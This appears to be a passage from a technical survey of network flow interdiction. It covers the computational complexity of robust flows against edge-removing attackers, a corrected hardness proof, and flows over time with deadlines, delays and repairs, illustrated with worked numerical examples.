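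In *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements*, Matuschke (2023) extends the method to other kinds of targets. The algorithm builds the distribution one set at a time, giving each set as much probability as it can without making the remaining targets impossible to meet. The number of steps is at most proportional to the square of the number of edges. The extension covers a weaker form of the conservation law in networks with cycles. Matuschke also shows that edge probabilities are enough for every possible set of targets only if the routes contain no odd cycle of a certain kind. Checkpoints 1, 4 and 5 form such a cycle, because each pair of them lies on a route that avoids the third.

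### Stealing from individual shipments

Another change to the rules makes the planner's problem easy even with a strict budget. In *Protection of Flows under Targeted Attacks* (Matuschke, McCormick and colleagues, 2016), the attacker steals chosen goods without blocking the edge they travel on. Stealing a ton on edge e costs c(e), and the attacker can spend at most B in total. The planner commits to a flow on paths, and the attacker sees it before choosing what to steal.

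The attacker has a simple best response, which is to rob paths in increasing order of their lowest edge cost c(e), each at its cheapest edge, until the budget runs out. By contrast, finding the k edges whose removal destroys the most flow is NP-hard when k can grow with the network, because the attacker must avoid paying twice to remove the same flow.

To find the best flow, the planner guesses γ, the highest cost per ton that the attacker ends up paying. Each path gets a weight equal to the lowest theft cost among its edges divided by γ, capped at 1. The planner then maximizes the weighted flow minus B/γ. For any γ, the result is a delivery that the planner can guarantee, and for the right γ it is the largest such delivery. Trying each edge's theft cost as γ and keeping the best result is enough. Each trial is a linear program with one variable per path, but shortest-path calculations can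 solve it in polynomial time without listing the paths.

Suppose every edge in a network shaped like the five-edge example can carry 6 tons. Theft costs 3 per ton on the guarded edges s→v, v→w and w→t, and 1 per ton on the unguarded edges s→w and v→t. The planner can send 6 tons along each of s→v→t and s→w→t, which both include an unguarded edge, or 6 tons along the fully guarded path s→v→w→t. If the attacker has a budget of B, the first plan delivers 12 − B tons after the theft and the second delivers 6 − B/3. With a budget of 6, the first plan is better, delivering 6 tons against 4. With a budget of 12, the first plan delivers nothing and the second still delivers 2 tons.

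Matuschke and colleagues also let the planner buy protection within a budget. If no edges are protected at the start, the problem remains solvable in polynomial time. If some edges already have protection and the planner can only add to it, the problem is NP-hard and does not even allow a useful approximation.

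## Why randomized play becomes hard when two or more edges can fail

In the path-based game, a small linear program finds the best play if the attacker can remove one edge. For two edges, the exact program has one variable for every path, and most networks have too many paths to list. A program of this size can still be easy to solve. The maximum-flow problem, for example, can also be written with one variable per path, and ordinary flow methods solve it without listing the paths. From 2007, researchers believed there was a proof that no such method exists for the two-edge game. The proof was found to be wrong in 2017, and a correct one appeared only in November 2025.

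### A proof that did not hold

Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair solved the one-edge case in *Maximizing residual flow under an arc destruction* (2001). Their algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of steps depends on the size of the network but not on the capacities. In *The maximum residual flow problem* (2007), Du and Chandrasekaran argued in two steps that the two-edge case is NP-hard.

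In the attacker's program from the previous section, the values y(e) along each path plus the probability that the attack hits the path must add up to at least 1. The separation problem is to check this condition for given values y(e) and attack probabilities α(R), or to find a path that violates it. As a first step, Du and Chandrasekaran proved that this problem is NP-hard for k = 2.

Shortest-path methods fail here because a single attack can remove two edges from the same path. Suppose the attacker removes edges a and b together half the time, and c and d together the other half. A path through a and b survives half the time, but a path through a and c never does. Whether an edge is worth using therefore depends on the other edges in the path.

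The second step used a theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver. For a set of solutions described by linear constraints, one can solve the separation problem exactly when one can optimize every linear objective over the set, both in polynomial time. Du and Chandrasekaran concluded that the attacker's program is as hard as its separation problem.

Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, showed that the game need not be hard just because separation is hard. Hard separation implies that some objectives are hard to optimize, but the attacker has only one kind of objective, the sum of u(e)y(e), in which every probability α(R) has weight zero. The hard objectives might therefore never occur in the game. This happens in the networks that Du and Chandrasekaran constructed. The game on these networks is trivial because each has a cut of two edges, and once the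 attacker removes it, nothing arrives, whatever the planner does.

The separation result is still correct. It shows that the planner's best reply to a given randomized attack on pairs of edges can be hard to find, but not whether the best strategies for the whole game are also hard to find.

By 2017, Bertsimas and colleagues had repeated the claim as an established result, and researchers had turned to approximation because the exact problem seemed too hard to solve. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* reported the error a month after Disser and Matuschke's paper came out, but six months later Ridremont, Watel and colleagues (2017) repeated the claim in *Adaptive Network Flow with k-Arc Destruction*.

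Disser and Matuschke proved that the game is NP-hard if k can grow with the network. They started from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has a given number of vertices that are all joined to each other. The networks in their proof have no more paths than edges, so the planner could easily list every path. The hard part is the attacker's choice of the k edges that destroy the most flow. If k is fixed at 2, the attacker can try every pair, so this proof could not be adapted to the case Du and Chandrasekaran had tried to settle.

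The game is easy when every edge has capacity 1. If the smallest cut has C edges and C is at least k, a maximum flow delivers C tons and loses at most k of them. No plan can guarantee more than C − k, because the attacker can remove k edges of that cut. Any maximum flow is therefore a robust flow. The game with two different capacities is as hard as the game with many, because one can replace an edge of capacity 5, for example, with an edge of very large capacity followed by five parallel edges of capacity 1. The attacker gains nothing from this change, since removing the large edge does the same damage as removing the original one.

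### Colouring a graph with flows

In November 2025, Matuschke proved that the path-based game is NP-hard for every constant k above 1. The proof avoids the separation problem. It starts with a game in which every edge has capacity 1 and the attacker may remove two edges together only if they are a compatible pair. The question is whether the planner can send ℓ tons so that no permitted attack destroys more than 1 ton.

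This restricted game can express fractional graph colouring, which can be seen as a scheduling problem. Each vertex of a graph must be active for one hour in total, and two vertices joined by an edge may never be active at the same time. The fractional chromatic number is the length, in hours, of the shortest such schedule. A triangle needs three hours, because no two of its vertices can be active together. A ring of five vertices needs two and a half, with each of the five pairs of non-neighbours active for half an hour. Ordinary colouring, which gives each vertex a single one-hour slot, would need three hours for this ring. Lund and Yannakakis proved in 1994 that deciding whether a graph can be scheduled within ℓ hours is NP-complete.

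Take a triangle with vertices A, B and C, and let ℓ = 3. The network has one stage for each edge of the triangle, and each stage consists of three parallel edges:

- Stage 1, for the edge AB, has an edge A1, an edge B1 and a neutral edge N1.
- Stage 2, for BC, has B2, C2 and N2.
- Stage 3, for AC, has A3, C3 and N3.

Every path uses one edge from each stage. Two edges are compatible if they belong to the same vertex, so the attacker may remove A1 with A3, B1 with B2, or C2 with C3. A flow of 3 tons fills every edge. Removing A1 and A3 destroys 2 tons minus the amount that travels over both. To limit the loss to 1 ton, the planner must send all the goods on A1 over A3 as well. The same is true of B's two edges and of C's.

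The planner can do this with 1 ton on each of three paths:

| Path | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's hour | A1 | N2 | A3 |
| B's hour | B1 | B2 | N3 |
| C's hour | N1 | C2 | C3 |

The number of tons sent along a path equals the number of hours for which its vertices are active. Two neighbouring vertices cannot share a path, because their edges are parallel edges in the same stage.

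Now let ℓ = 2, which leaves only two edges in each stage and removes the neutral ones. Each path has three edges, so it can contain both edges of at most one vertex. If the 2 tons of flow are split evenly among the three vertices, 2/3 of a ton passes through both edges of each pair. This is the best the planner can do, and removing one pair then destroys 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 tons. The planner therefore cannot limit the loss to 1 ton, which corresponds to the fact that a triangle cannot be scheduled in two hours.

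The same construction works for any graph. The planner can keep the loss to 1 ton exactly when ℓ hours are enough, so an algorithm for the restricted game would solve fractional colouring. For a budget above 2, the construction adds direct edges from source to sink that are compatible with every other edge, and each added edge raises the budget, the flow and the permitted loss by 1.

### Letting the attacker remove any pair

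In the real game, the attacker can remove any two edges. Matuschke makes incompatible pairs unattractive by sending extra goods over both edges, so that removing the second one destroys less. In a simplified version of the construction, a network with M edges changes as follows:

1. Every original edge gets capacity M, with short entrance and exit edges that still let through only 1 ton of the original flow.
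2. For every incompatible pair, 1 ton of extra goods has to travel over both edges, using a new link between them.
3. Edges with compatible partners carry extra goods of their own, so that every original edge has M − 1 tons of extra goods and room for 1 ton of the original flow.

These extra goods have their own starting points and destinations, so the network is multi-commodity, meaning it carries several kinds of goods at once. Matuschke shows that the planner has essentially no choice about how to route them.

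The triangle's network with ℓ = 3 has M = 9. Removing two incompatible edges destroys at most 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 tons, because at least 1 ton passes through both. Removing a compatible pair destroys 8 + 8 tons of extra goods plus some of the original flow. If the planner uses the three paths in the table, the loss from the original flow is 1 ton, and the total is again 17. If A's goods are split between different paths, the total can reach 18. So the planner can keep every loss down to 17 exactly when the original flow describes a valid schedule. With ℓ = 2, M is 6 and the corresponding limit is 11, but the smallest worst-case loss the planner can achieve is 5 + 5 + 4/3, or 11⅓ tons.

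The last step turns this into an ordinary network with one source and one sink. If all the starting points were simply joined to one source and all the destinations to one sink, goods that enter at one commodity's starting point could leave at another's destination. Matuschke therefore surrounds the network with more edges that penalize the planner for such mixing.

For k = 2, each extra commodity enters through a gate of capacity M + 1 and leaves through several exit edges of capacity M − 1, one for each ton it has to deliver. An attacker who removes a gate and an exit edge that share no goods destroys 2M tons. The limit is 2M − 1, so every gate must share at least 1 ton with every exit edge. Direct links let the planner send this ton from a gate to the exits of other commodities. There is no direct link to the commodity's own exits, so the shared ton has to cross the original network from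 the right starting point to the right destination. (The remaining commodity, which includes the original flow, has no gate. A count of the capacities shows that its goods also arrive where they should.)

These steps leave k unchanged and need only capacities bounded by a polynomial in the network's size, so the game is hard even when all its numbers are small. Combined with Disser and Matuschke's trick of splitting edges, this implies that the two-edge game is NP-hard even with only two different capacities.

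### When the budget is part of the input

If k can grow with the network, the path-based game is probably harder than any problem in NP. Matuschke proves that it is hard for the class P^NP[log]. An algorithm for a problem in this class runs in polynomial time but may also call a subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. The number of calls may grow only as the logarithm of the input size. One problem in this class is to decide whether the largest clique in a graph has an odd number of vertices. Each call can check whether the graph has a clique with at least m vertices, so binary search finds the size of the largest clique in a 1,000-vertex graph with at most ten calls.

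The proof uses a theorem by Klaus Wagner. Imagine a list of NP questions in which every "yes" comes before every "no". By Wagner's theorem, a problem is P^NP[log]-hard if it can express whether the number of yeses is odd. Matuschke groups the questions into consecutive pairs, so that the number is odd exactly when some pair has the answers yes and no. Each pair becomes one part of a network:

- The first question becomes a clique problem for the attacker. Each vertex of a graph is a direct edge from source to sink, and two such edges are compatible if their vertices are joined.
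- The second question becomes a flow problem for the planner, like the one for the triangle.

The attacker exceeds the permitted loss in this part only if the clique exists and the planner has no safe flow, meaning the answers are yes and no. Edges in different parts are incompatible, so the attacker must succeed within a single part. The attacker therefore wins exactly when the number of yes answers is odd. The construction that removes the restriction on the attacker turns this into an ordinary path-based game.

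This result limits what integer programming can do. If a mixed-integer program of polynomial size could tell whether the planner can guarantee L tons, its solution would be a short proof of every "yes", so the question would be in NP. By Matuschke's result, that would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes above NP that most researchers believe are all different. The path-based game with a general budget therefore almost certainly has no compact program like the one Wood found for fixed attacks, and it almost certainly can't be solved by combining the answers to a constant number of NP questions.

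A very large program, built up piece by piece, could still solve particular cases. If k is constant, even a compact program remains possible in principle. Some best plan then uses relatively few paths, and one can check its guarantee by trying every attack, so the planner's question is in NP.

### Flows in whole units

The planner's problem gets even harder if every path must carry a whole number of tons and the planner commits to a single plan that the attacker sees. This version is still easy when the attacker can remove only one edge, but Disser and Matuschke proved that with two removable edges it is NP-hard to tell whether the best guarantee is 2 tons or 3, even when no capacity exceeds 3. So no polynomial-time algorithm can have an approximation ratio below 3/2 unless P = NP. With divisible goods, the capped-flow program from the previous section achieves a ratio of 4/3 for k = 2.

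If every capacity is 1 or 2, the whole-unit problem is easy for any k. Let F₁ be the maximum flow when every edge is limited to 1 ton, and F₂ the maximum flow with the real capacities. The best guarantee is the largest of F₁ − k, F₂ − 2k and zero. For example, suppose four parallel edges join source to sink, two with capacity 2 and two with capacity 1. Then F₁ is 4 and F₂ is 6. If one edge is removed, the best guarantee is 4 tons, which the planner gets by filling every edge. If three are removed, it is 1 ton, which the planner can get by sending 1 ton on each edge.

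For general capacities and a general k, Matuschke proves that the whole-unit problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of deciding whether some choice holds up against every possible reply. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether r vertices can be deleted from a graph so that no clique of ℓ vertices remains. In the network, one path runs through the edges for all the deleted vertices. An attack based on a clique that contains a deleted vertex hits this path twice and wastes a removal. The attacker makes the problem this hard, since without one, a maximum flow in whole units can be found in polynomial time.

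### The versions side by side

| Version | One edge | Constant k of 2 or more | k part of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack, planner sees it | Polynomial | Polynomial, by trying every set | Strongly NP-hard |
| Randomized attack, edge-based | Polynomial | Polynomial, by a large linear program | Strongly NP-hard |
| Randomized attack, path-based | Polynomial | NP-hard | P^NP[log]-hard |
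| Planner commits to whole units on paths | Polynomial | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Path-based with a price for each attack, no budget | Polynomial for any number of edges | (no budget) | (no budget) |

When k is constant, randomizing makes the path-based game NP-hard, although the deterministic version can be solved in polynomial time. This is unusual because allowing mixtures normally makes a problem easier. For example, Wood's integer program becomes an easy linear program when its variables can take fractional values.

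When the budget is constant, the best fixed attack is easy to find, because one can try every set of edges within the budget and calculate the maximum flow that remains. A randomized attack is a probability distribution over these sets. There are infinitely many distributions, and evaluating one requires finding the planner's best reply to it. That reply is hard to find because the planner must choose complete paths before knowing which pair of edges will fail.

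In the edge-based game, the planner also faces a hidden attack but can choose paths after it. This game can be solved in polynomial time for constant k, so randomizing alone does not cause the difficulty. Ridremont and colleagues give a linear program for it whose numbers of variables and constraints grow like m^(k+1) on a network with m edges. That is polynomial but soon becomes impractical. On the 20-by-20 grid from the previous section, going from two removable edges to three raises the number of variables from 219 million to about 55 billion.

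A strict budget adds to the difficulty. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet give a polynomial method for priced attacks, which needs only the removal probability of each edge, and contrast this with the game with a budget, which is NP-hard.

### What is still unknown

Three questions about the path-based game appear to be open as of December 2026. One is how hard the game is with a general budget. The P^NP[log] result is a lower bound, so the game may be harder than that. Nobody has even shown that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

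The answer may depend on how many paths an optimal strategy needs. For constant k, relatively few paths are enough. For general k, both the number of paths and the number of attacks can be exponential, and Matuschke asks whether there are networks on which every optimal strategy must use exponentially many of them. If the planner could always manage with polynomially many paths, deciding whether a given delivery is possible would be in Σ₂ᵖ, and therefore in PSPACE, because one could write down the plan and ask whether any attack defeats it.

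*Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) studies a different game, about dividing a graph, in which a related difficulty occurs. A natural way to find optimal mixed strategies in that game is to start with a few pure strategies and keep adding best responses. This can take exponentially many rounds, although it may work well in practice when only a few pure strategies matter. It is not known whether the method can also take exponentially many rounds in the path-based flow game.

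The third question is how closely an algorithm can approximate the value. The approximation ratio of every known algorithm, including the capped-flow program, grows in proportion to k. The only known hardness result is that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can come within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum in time polynomial in both the network's size and 1/ε. An algorithm with the same constant ratio for every k could still exist.

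Matuschke suggests using the game with compatible edges to look for stronger hardness results, but the present construction works only for exactly optimal flows. In the triangle's network with ℓ = 2, the planner loses 11⅓ tons instead of 11 when the schedule is impossible. An error of a few per cent could hide this difference, so a proof that approximation is hard would need a construction with a much wider gap.

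For the edge-based game with a constant budget, Ridremont and colleagues ask for a faster algorithm that works directly on the network, as the standard maximum-flow algorithms do, instead of through a huge linear program. They doubt that the method for one edge, a version of Newton's method, extends to two. They also suggest that when k is part of the input, finding an optimal flow might be easier than calculating how much of it would survive, so a planner could have an optimal flow without knowing how much it guarantees.

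## Deadlines and routing flow within a time horizon

So far, we have assumed that goods cross the network instantly, and we have measured delivery in tons per day. But real goods take time to travel, and supplies that arrive too late may be worth nothing. We now give each edge e a travel time τ(e) and count only goods that reach the sink by a deadline T, called the time horizon. The capacity u(e) becomes the maximum amount that can enter edge e per hour. The planner chooses a flow over time, which specifies how fast goods enter each edge at each moment.

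### Repeating a path flow until the deadline

Skutella (2023), in *An Introduction to Transshipments Over Time*, traces the subject to Ford and Fulkerson, who solved the planner's problem without an attacker in 1958. They showed that there is always a best plan of a simple kind. The planner sends goods into each path P at a constant rate x(P), starting at time 0 and stopping when goods could no longer arrive on time. A path that takes τ(P) hours is therefore in use for T − τ(P) hours, and the total delivery is

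Σ x(P)(T − τ(P)), over the paths with τ(P) ≤ T.

This is a temporally repeated flow, or repeated flow for short. To find the best rates, Ford and Fulkerson treat travel times as costs, add an edge from t back to s with unlimited capacity and cost −T, and find a minimum-cost circulation, which is a flow that runs in loops. A loop through P costs τ(P) − T per ton, so a minimum-cost circulation maximizes the sum above. The deadline appears only as the cost of the added edge, so the method takes polynomial time even for very long horizons.

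Suppose every edge in the five-edge network takes one hour to cross and the capacities are in tons per hour. The planner sends 3 tons an hour along each of the two short paths and 2 tons an hour along s→v→w→t. Within T hours, where T ≥ 3, these flows deliver 3(T − 2) + 3(T − 2) + 2(T − 3) = 8T − 18 tons, or 62 tons in ten hours.

The best flow rates can depend on the deadline. If shared edges force a choice between one three-hour path and two four-hour paths, each carrying 1 ton an hour, then by a deadline of T hours the single path delivers T − 3 tons and the pair delivers 2(T − 4) tons. The single path is better when T = 4, but the pair has overtaken it by T = 6.

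### Why a short deadline can help the attacker

Suppose two separate routes lead from s to t, each carrying 1 ton an hour. One takes 2 hours and the other 4. The attacker may remove one route for the whole period and chooses the faster one.

| Deadline T | Delivery with both routes | Delivery after the attack | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 tons | 0 tons | 0% |
| 5 hours | 4 tons | 1 ton | 25% |
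| 12 hours | 18 tons | 8 tons | 44% |

Removing either route would halve the hourly flow if there were no deadline. But when goods must arrive within four hours, removing the faster route stops all deliveries, because nothing sent by the slower route arrives in time. As the deadline T grows, the two-hour difference between the routes matters less, and the share of deliveries left after the removal approaches one half.

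A longer deadline never reduces the amount that survives the best attack, but it can reduce the share. In the five-edge network, removing s→v leaves 3(T − 2) tons, which is 3 of 6 tons at T = 3 but only 24 of 62 at T = 10. The share falls because the attack also cuts off the slowest path, which contributes more as the deadline gets longer. A short deadline therefore helps the attacker most when the planner's spare routes are slower than the ones under attack.

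The best target can also change with the time horizon T. If one route carries 1 ton an hour and takes 2 hours, and another carries 3 tons an hour and takes 8, the attacker should remove the fast, narrow route when T is below 11 hours and the slow, wide one when T is above 11.

### The time-expanded network

Another way to handle time is to build it into the network. The time-expanded network has a copy of every node for each hour from 1 to T. An edge that takes three hours to cross becomes a set of edges, each running from one hour's copy of its starting node to the copy of its end node three hours later. Waiting edges of unlimited capacity join each copy of a node to the next hour's copy, so goods can stay in place. A flow over time in hourly steps is then an ordinary flow in the larger network, and ordinary maximum-flow methods can find the best one. The same construction can represent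 vehicles that move, wait and return.

The disadvantage of a time-expanded network is its size. Over T time steps, a network with n nodes expands to nT nodes. For a network the size of Harris and Ross's, with 44 nodes and 105 links, planning a 30-day month by the hour takes 31,680 nodes and about 107,000 edges if each link runs one way. Planning by the minute multiplies both numbers by about 60.

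The network grows linearly with the deadline T but exponentially with the number of digits in T. The deadline 1,000,000 takes 20 binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the range of possible deadlines and so the size of the largest possible network. A method whose running time is polynomial in T but not in the number of digits in T is called pseudo-polynomial.

Longer time steps reduce the size of the time-expanded network. *Generalized Flows over Time* (2026), which deals with goods that may shrink or grow in transit, gives an example with a deadline of 5 and steps of 2. In the condensed network, the deadline becomes 6, the next multiple of 2, and an edge that carries 1 unit of flow per time unit has a capacity of 2 per step.

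### One removal deletes many copies

Applying the static interdiction methods directly to the time-expanded network would give the wrong answer. In the two-route example with T = 12, the fast route has ten copies and the slow one eight. Removing one edge of the expanded network stops only 1 ton, but an attacker who destroys the real road removes all ten copies. The integer program therefore needs a single removal variable shared by all copies of an edge.

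Such a variable makes the expanded network unnecessary for an attack that lasts the whole horizon. Because the waiting edges have unlimited capacity, each node i in a finite cut moves from the sink's side to the source's side at most once, at time α(i). Goods cross the cut on an edge e from i to j if they leave i after α(i) and reach j before α(j). They can start during α(j) − α(i) − τ(e) hours, if this number is positive. Skutella calls the set of times α(i) a cut over time, and its capacity is the sum over all edges of these hours multiplied by u(e).

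Putting these times into Wood's program in place of the labels 0 and 1 gives:

minimize Σ u(e)y(e)
subject to y(e) + (T − τ(e))r(e) ≥ α(j) − α(i) − τ(e) for every edge e from i to j,
Σ r(e) ≤ k,
α(s) = 0, α(t) = T, 0 ≤ α(i) ≤ T, y(e) ≥ 0, and r(e) equal to 0 or 1.

The program leaves out edges that take longer than T. In the two-route example at T = 12, the edges contribute 10 and 8 tons, and removing the first leaves 8. With T = 1 and no travel times, the program is the same as Wood's original.

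For a planner who must commit before an attack, a deadline also changes how the cap θ applies. In the static game with one removable edge, θ limited the flow on each edge, but with a deadline it must limit the total flow carried by all the copies of an edge. The problem is still a linear program, but it is no longer an ordinary flow problem with a separate limit on each edge, and its size grows with T.

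### Edges that are removed, closed for a time or delayed

An attack may destroy an edge for the whole horizon, close it from a certain moment or only slow it down. The two-route example with T = 12 shows how much this matters:

| Attack on the fast route | Tons by the fast route | Total delivery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 |
| Removed for the whole horizon | 0 | 8 |
| Closed from hour 5, with goods already on it getting through | 5 | 13 |
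| Closed from hour 3 to hour 7, then repaired | 6 | 14 |
| Delayed by 3 hours throughout | 7 | 15 |

Removing an edge for the whole horizon models a destroyed bridge that nobody can replace before the deadline. If the attacker can choose when to close an edge permanently, closing it as early as possible is always best. The attacker has to weigh when to strike if the planner repairs edges or if the attacker's resources become available gradually.

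Delays are a suitable way to model congestion, checkpoints and damaged track. A delay of d hours reduces the amount the planner delivers by d times the rate on the route, as long as goods can still arrive on time. A three-hour delay on either route reduces deliveries by 3 tons at both T = 12 and T = 100. At T = 5, however, the same delay on the fast route does as much damage as removing the route.

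### Plans that must survive delays

*Robust Flows over Time* (Gottschalk, Koster and colleagues, 2016) studies a planner who commits to routes, rates and departure times before the attacker delays up to k edges. The goods cannot wait at nodes or change route. Each combination of delays gives a different time-expanded network, so no single expanded network represents the whole game.

Delays can also cause two shipments that would have used an edge in different hours to reach it together and exceed its capacity. Gottschalk and colleagues require a plan to respect the capacities up to time T no matter which k edges the attacker delays. They prove that even checking whether a given plan meets this requirement is NP-hard.

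The proof starts from the clique problem. Each vertex i of a graph becomes a network edge that the attacker can delay by 2ⁱ hours. For each edge of the graph, the plan sends 1 ton through the two network edges that represent its end vertices. Each ton is timed to reach a last edge, which all the shipments share, at a critical hour only if the attacker delays both of those network edges.

For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the possible delays are 2, 4 and 8 hours and the critical hour is 16. The three shipments normally reach the last edge at hours 10, 6 and 4. If the attacker delays all three edges, the shipments take 2 + 4, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8 hours longer, so they all arrive at hour 16. The plan fails because the last edge can carry only 2 tons an hour. In general, r delays can overload the last edge exactly when the graph contains r vertices all joined to each other.

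Repeated flows avoid this difficulty, because delays cannot overload an edge if the rates on all the paths through it add up to no more than its capacity. But repeated flows may deliver much less than the best plan. Suppose two edges lead from s to a junction, with travel times of 0 and 1 hours. A shared edge with no travel time leads from there to a second junction, and two more edges, again with travel times of 0 and 1 hours, lead from the second junction to t. Each edge can carry 1 ton an hour, the deadline is 2 hours, and the attacker can block any one edge except the shared one.

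In the first hour, the planner can send 1 ton by the fast edge and then the slow one, and another ton by the slow edge and then the fast one. The two shipments cross the shared edge in different hours and have no other edge in common, so 1 ton always arrives. A repeated flow has to leave room on the shared edge for both paths the whole time, so their rates add up to at most 1 ton per hour. Each path delivers for only one hour, and the attacker can cut the one with the higher rate, so at most half a ton is certain to arrive. Sending goods along both fast edges doesn't help, because an attack on either edge stops them.

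With more parallel edges, the best plan can guarantee T times as much as the best repeated flow, where T = k + 1. For T = 10 and nine blocked edges, the best plan guarantees 1 ton and the best repeated flow guarantees 0.1 tons. Even if every path takes no longer than T, including its delays, the ratio between the two guarantees can be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about 2.9 for T = 10.

Gottschalk and colleagues also prove upper limits on this ratio. For attacks that block an edge completely, the ratio is at most on the order of w log T, where w depends on how the paths overlap in time. Each path can use a given edge only during a certain window if its goods are to arrive by T. For each edge, there is a smallest set of moments that includes at least one from every path's window, and w is the size of the largest such set across all edges. If the network has no directed cycles and every path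 fits within the deadline, w is 1. For attacks that only slow goods down, the limit is also multiplied by η, the largest ratio between what a path delivers normally and what it delivers when slowed down.

If all delays are finite, an attack can reduce the amount a repeated flow delivers by at most k times the largest product of delay and capacity. This bound stays fixed as the deadline T grows, while the total delivery keeps increasing, so the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of the total.

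The best repeated flow is also easy to find if every path, including its worst delays, takes no longer than T. Write d(e) for the possible delay on edge e. Because Σ x(P)(T − τ(P)) equals T times the total flow rate minus Σ τ(e)x(e), one can write the linear program of Gottschalk and colleagues using edges instead of paths:

maximize T × (total flow rate) − Σ τ(e)x(e) − kθ − Σ z(e)
subject to flow conservation, 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e), θ + z(e) ≥ d(e)x(e), and θ, z(e) ≥ 0.

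The last two terms of the objective subtract the sum of the k largest values of d(e)x(e), which is the damage from the worst k delays. Delays on the same path add up, so the attacker loses nothing by delaying the same goods twice, unlike in the path-based removal game.

The static game with removals is the special case of the deadline game with T = 1 and no travel times, so Matuschke's proof that the path-based game is NP-hard for every constant k above 1 also applies with deadlines. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if rates must be whole numbers, the problem is hard even for k = 1, because no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a guarantee of 1 ton from a guarantee of nothing unless P = NP. They left open how hard it is to find the best plan for k = 1 when rates can be fractions.

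### Assigning goods to parts of routes

Biefel, Kuchlbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Static and Dynamic Maximum Flows*, let the planner assign goods to subpaths, which can be anything from a single edge to a whole route. At every moment, the flow arriving at a node must be at least as large as the flow leaving it, whichever k edges the attacker delays. Nodes discard any surplus, so the planner can send extra goods towards a junction in case some are delayed.

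Suppose travel takes no time, two edges of capacity 10 lead to a junction, and ten edges of capacity 1 lead from the junction to the sink. The attacker removes one edge. With whole routes, the planner can send only 10 tons in total and must divide them 5 and 5 between the large edges, so 5 tons are certain to arrive. With single-edge subpaths, the planner sends 10 tons on each large edge, so 10 tons reach the junction even if one of them fails. The worst attack then removes a small edge and leaves 9 tons.

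Using only single-edge subpaths can also guarantee less than using only whole routes. If two separate routes of capacity 1 each pass through their own intermediate node, whole routes guarantee 1 ton. Single-edge subpaths guarantee nothing, because each intermediate node could lose its only supply, so the plan may not commit any flow out of it. Allowing every kind of subpath is at least as good as either restriction. The same comparisons hold with a deadline.

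For single-edge subpaths with a deadline, Biefel and colleagues give a linear program that finds the best plan for any k (their Theorem 4.4). It has up to two variables per edge and one per node for every time step, or about 2.3 million variables for Royset and Wood's road network with 100 time steps. The method is polynomial in the deadline T itself, so it is pseudo-polynomial if T is written in binary, although Biefel and colleagues call it polynomial.

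Biefel and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that the whole-route version is NP-hard even if the attacker can delay only one edge, which would answer the question left open by Gottschalk and colleagues. Their proof starts from the partition problem, in which a list of whole numbers must be divided into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a stage with two edges, one slower than the other by that number of hours. They set the deadline so that two routes with no shared edge can both meet it only if the numbers can be divided equally. They conclude that the planner can guarantee a positive delivery exactly when such a division exists.

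The printed argument has a gap, because the planner may use more than two routes. The numbers 2, 2 and 2 cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. They give three stages, each with travel times of 12 and 14 hours, and a deadline of 40 hours. Two routes without a common edge would take 78 hours together, and neither may take more than 39, so both would have to take exactly 39. This is impossible because all the travel times are even.

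But the planner can use three routes, each with the slow edge at a different stage. Each route takes 38 hours and can carry half a ton an hour for two hours without exceeding the capacity of 1. If a fast edge fails, the route that uses the slow edge at that stage still delivers 1 ton. If a slow edge fails, the other two routes survive. So the planner guarantees at least 1 ton even though no equal division exists.

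The theorem may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it. Theorem 4.6, the corresponding result for all subpaths, relies on the same network for k = 1.

### Attacks spread over several periods

If the planner repairs edges, the attacker must decide when to attack as well as which edges to target. Derbes (1997) computed such attack schedules in *Efficiently Interdicting A Time-Expanded Transshipment Network*. An attack closes an edge until it is repaired, after which the edge has its full capacity again and can be attacked again. Goods count only if they arrive before a cutoff.

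Derbes replaced the attacker's budget limit with a penalty for each unit of budget used, as in the Lagrangian relaxation described earlier. The method uses binary search to find the penalty that gives the highest lower bound on the delivery, and keeps the best schedule it finds within the budget. The difference between that schedule's delivery and the lower bound shows how far from optimal the schedule could be.

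The expanded test networks ranged from 525 nodes and 1,344 edges to 40,400 nodes and 153,419 edges. On a workstation of the time, the method took 1,729.5 seconds (about 29 minutes) on the largest, which is equivalent to 101 copies of a 400-node network. Derbes found near-optimal schedules for 13 of the 24 networks. Without the time dimension, the largest network had 400 nodes and took 31 seconds, and the method found the best attack in 7 of 12 cases.

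Once the attacker has fixed a schedule, the network's capacities change at known times. *A special case of maximum flow over time with network changes* (Chawla and Sheridan, 2026) shows how the planner can calculate the largest delivery without copying the network for every time step, provided that all edges have the same travel time and goods can wait at nodes. Because the effects of a change spread one edge at a time, the calculation needs only the start and end times, the times when a capacity changes, and the times that are a whole number of travel times before or after any of these, where that number is at most the number of nodes.

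For a network with ten nodes where one edge closes once, the condensed network has at most 84 moments and 840 copies of nodes. With a deadline of a million steps, the full expanded network would have about 10 million copies. The condensed network gives the value of the maximum flow over time, but not the flow itself.

If capacities never change, some best plan never stores goods on the way, as Ford and Fulkerson showed. Waiting is essential when capacities do change. If goods cannot wait, it is NP-hard to decide whether even one unit can arrive, a result that Chawla and Sheridan credit to Zeitz. The goods may have to reach an edge exactly when it is open, so the planner has to find a route whose travel times add up to a particular number.

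Repeated flows can also speed up the search for the best attack. *Multi-Period Max Flow Network Interdiction with Restructuring* (Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Rad and Kakhki used them in a Benders decomposition in 2013. Removing edge e reduces a repeated flow by at most the sum of x(P)(T − τ(P)) over the paths through e. The method therefore needs only one number per edge for each flow on its growing list, however long the horizon is.

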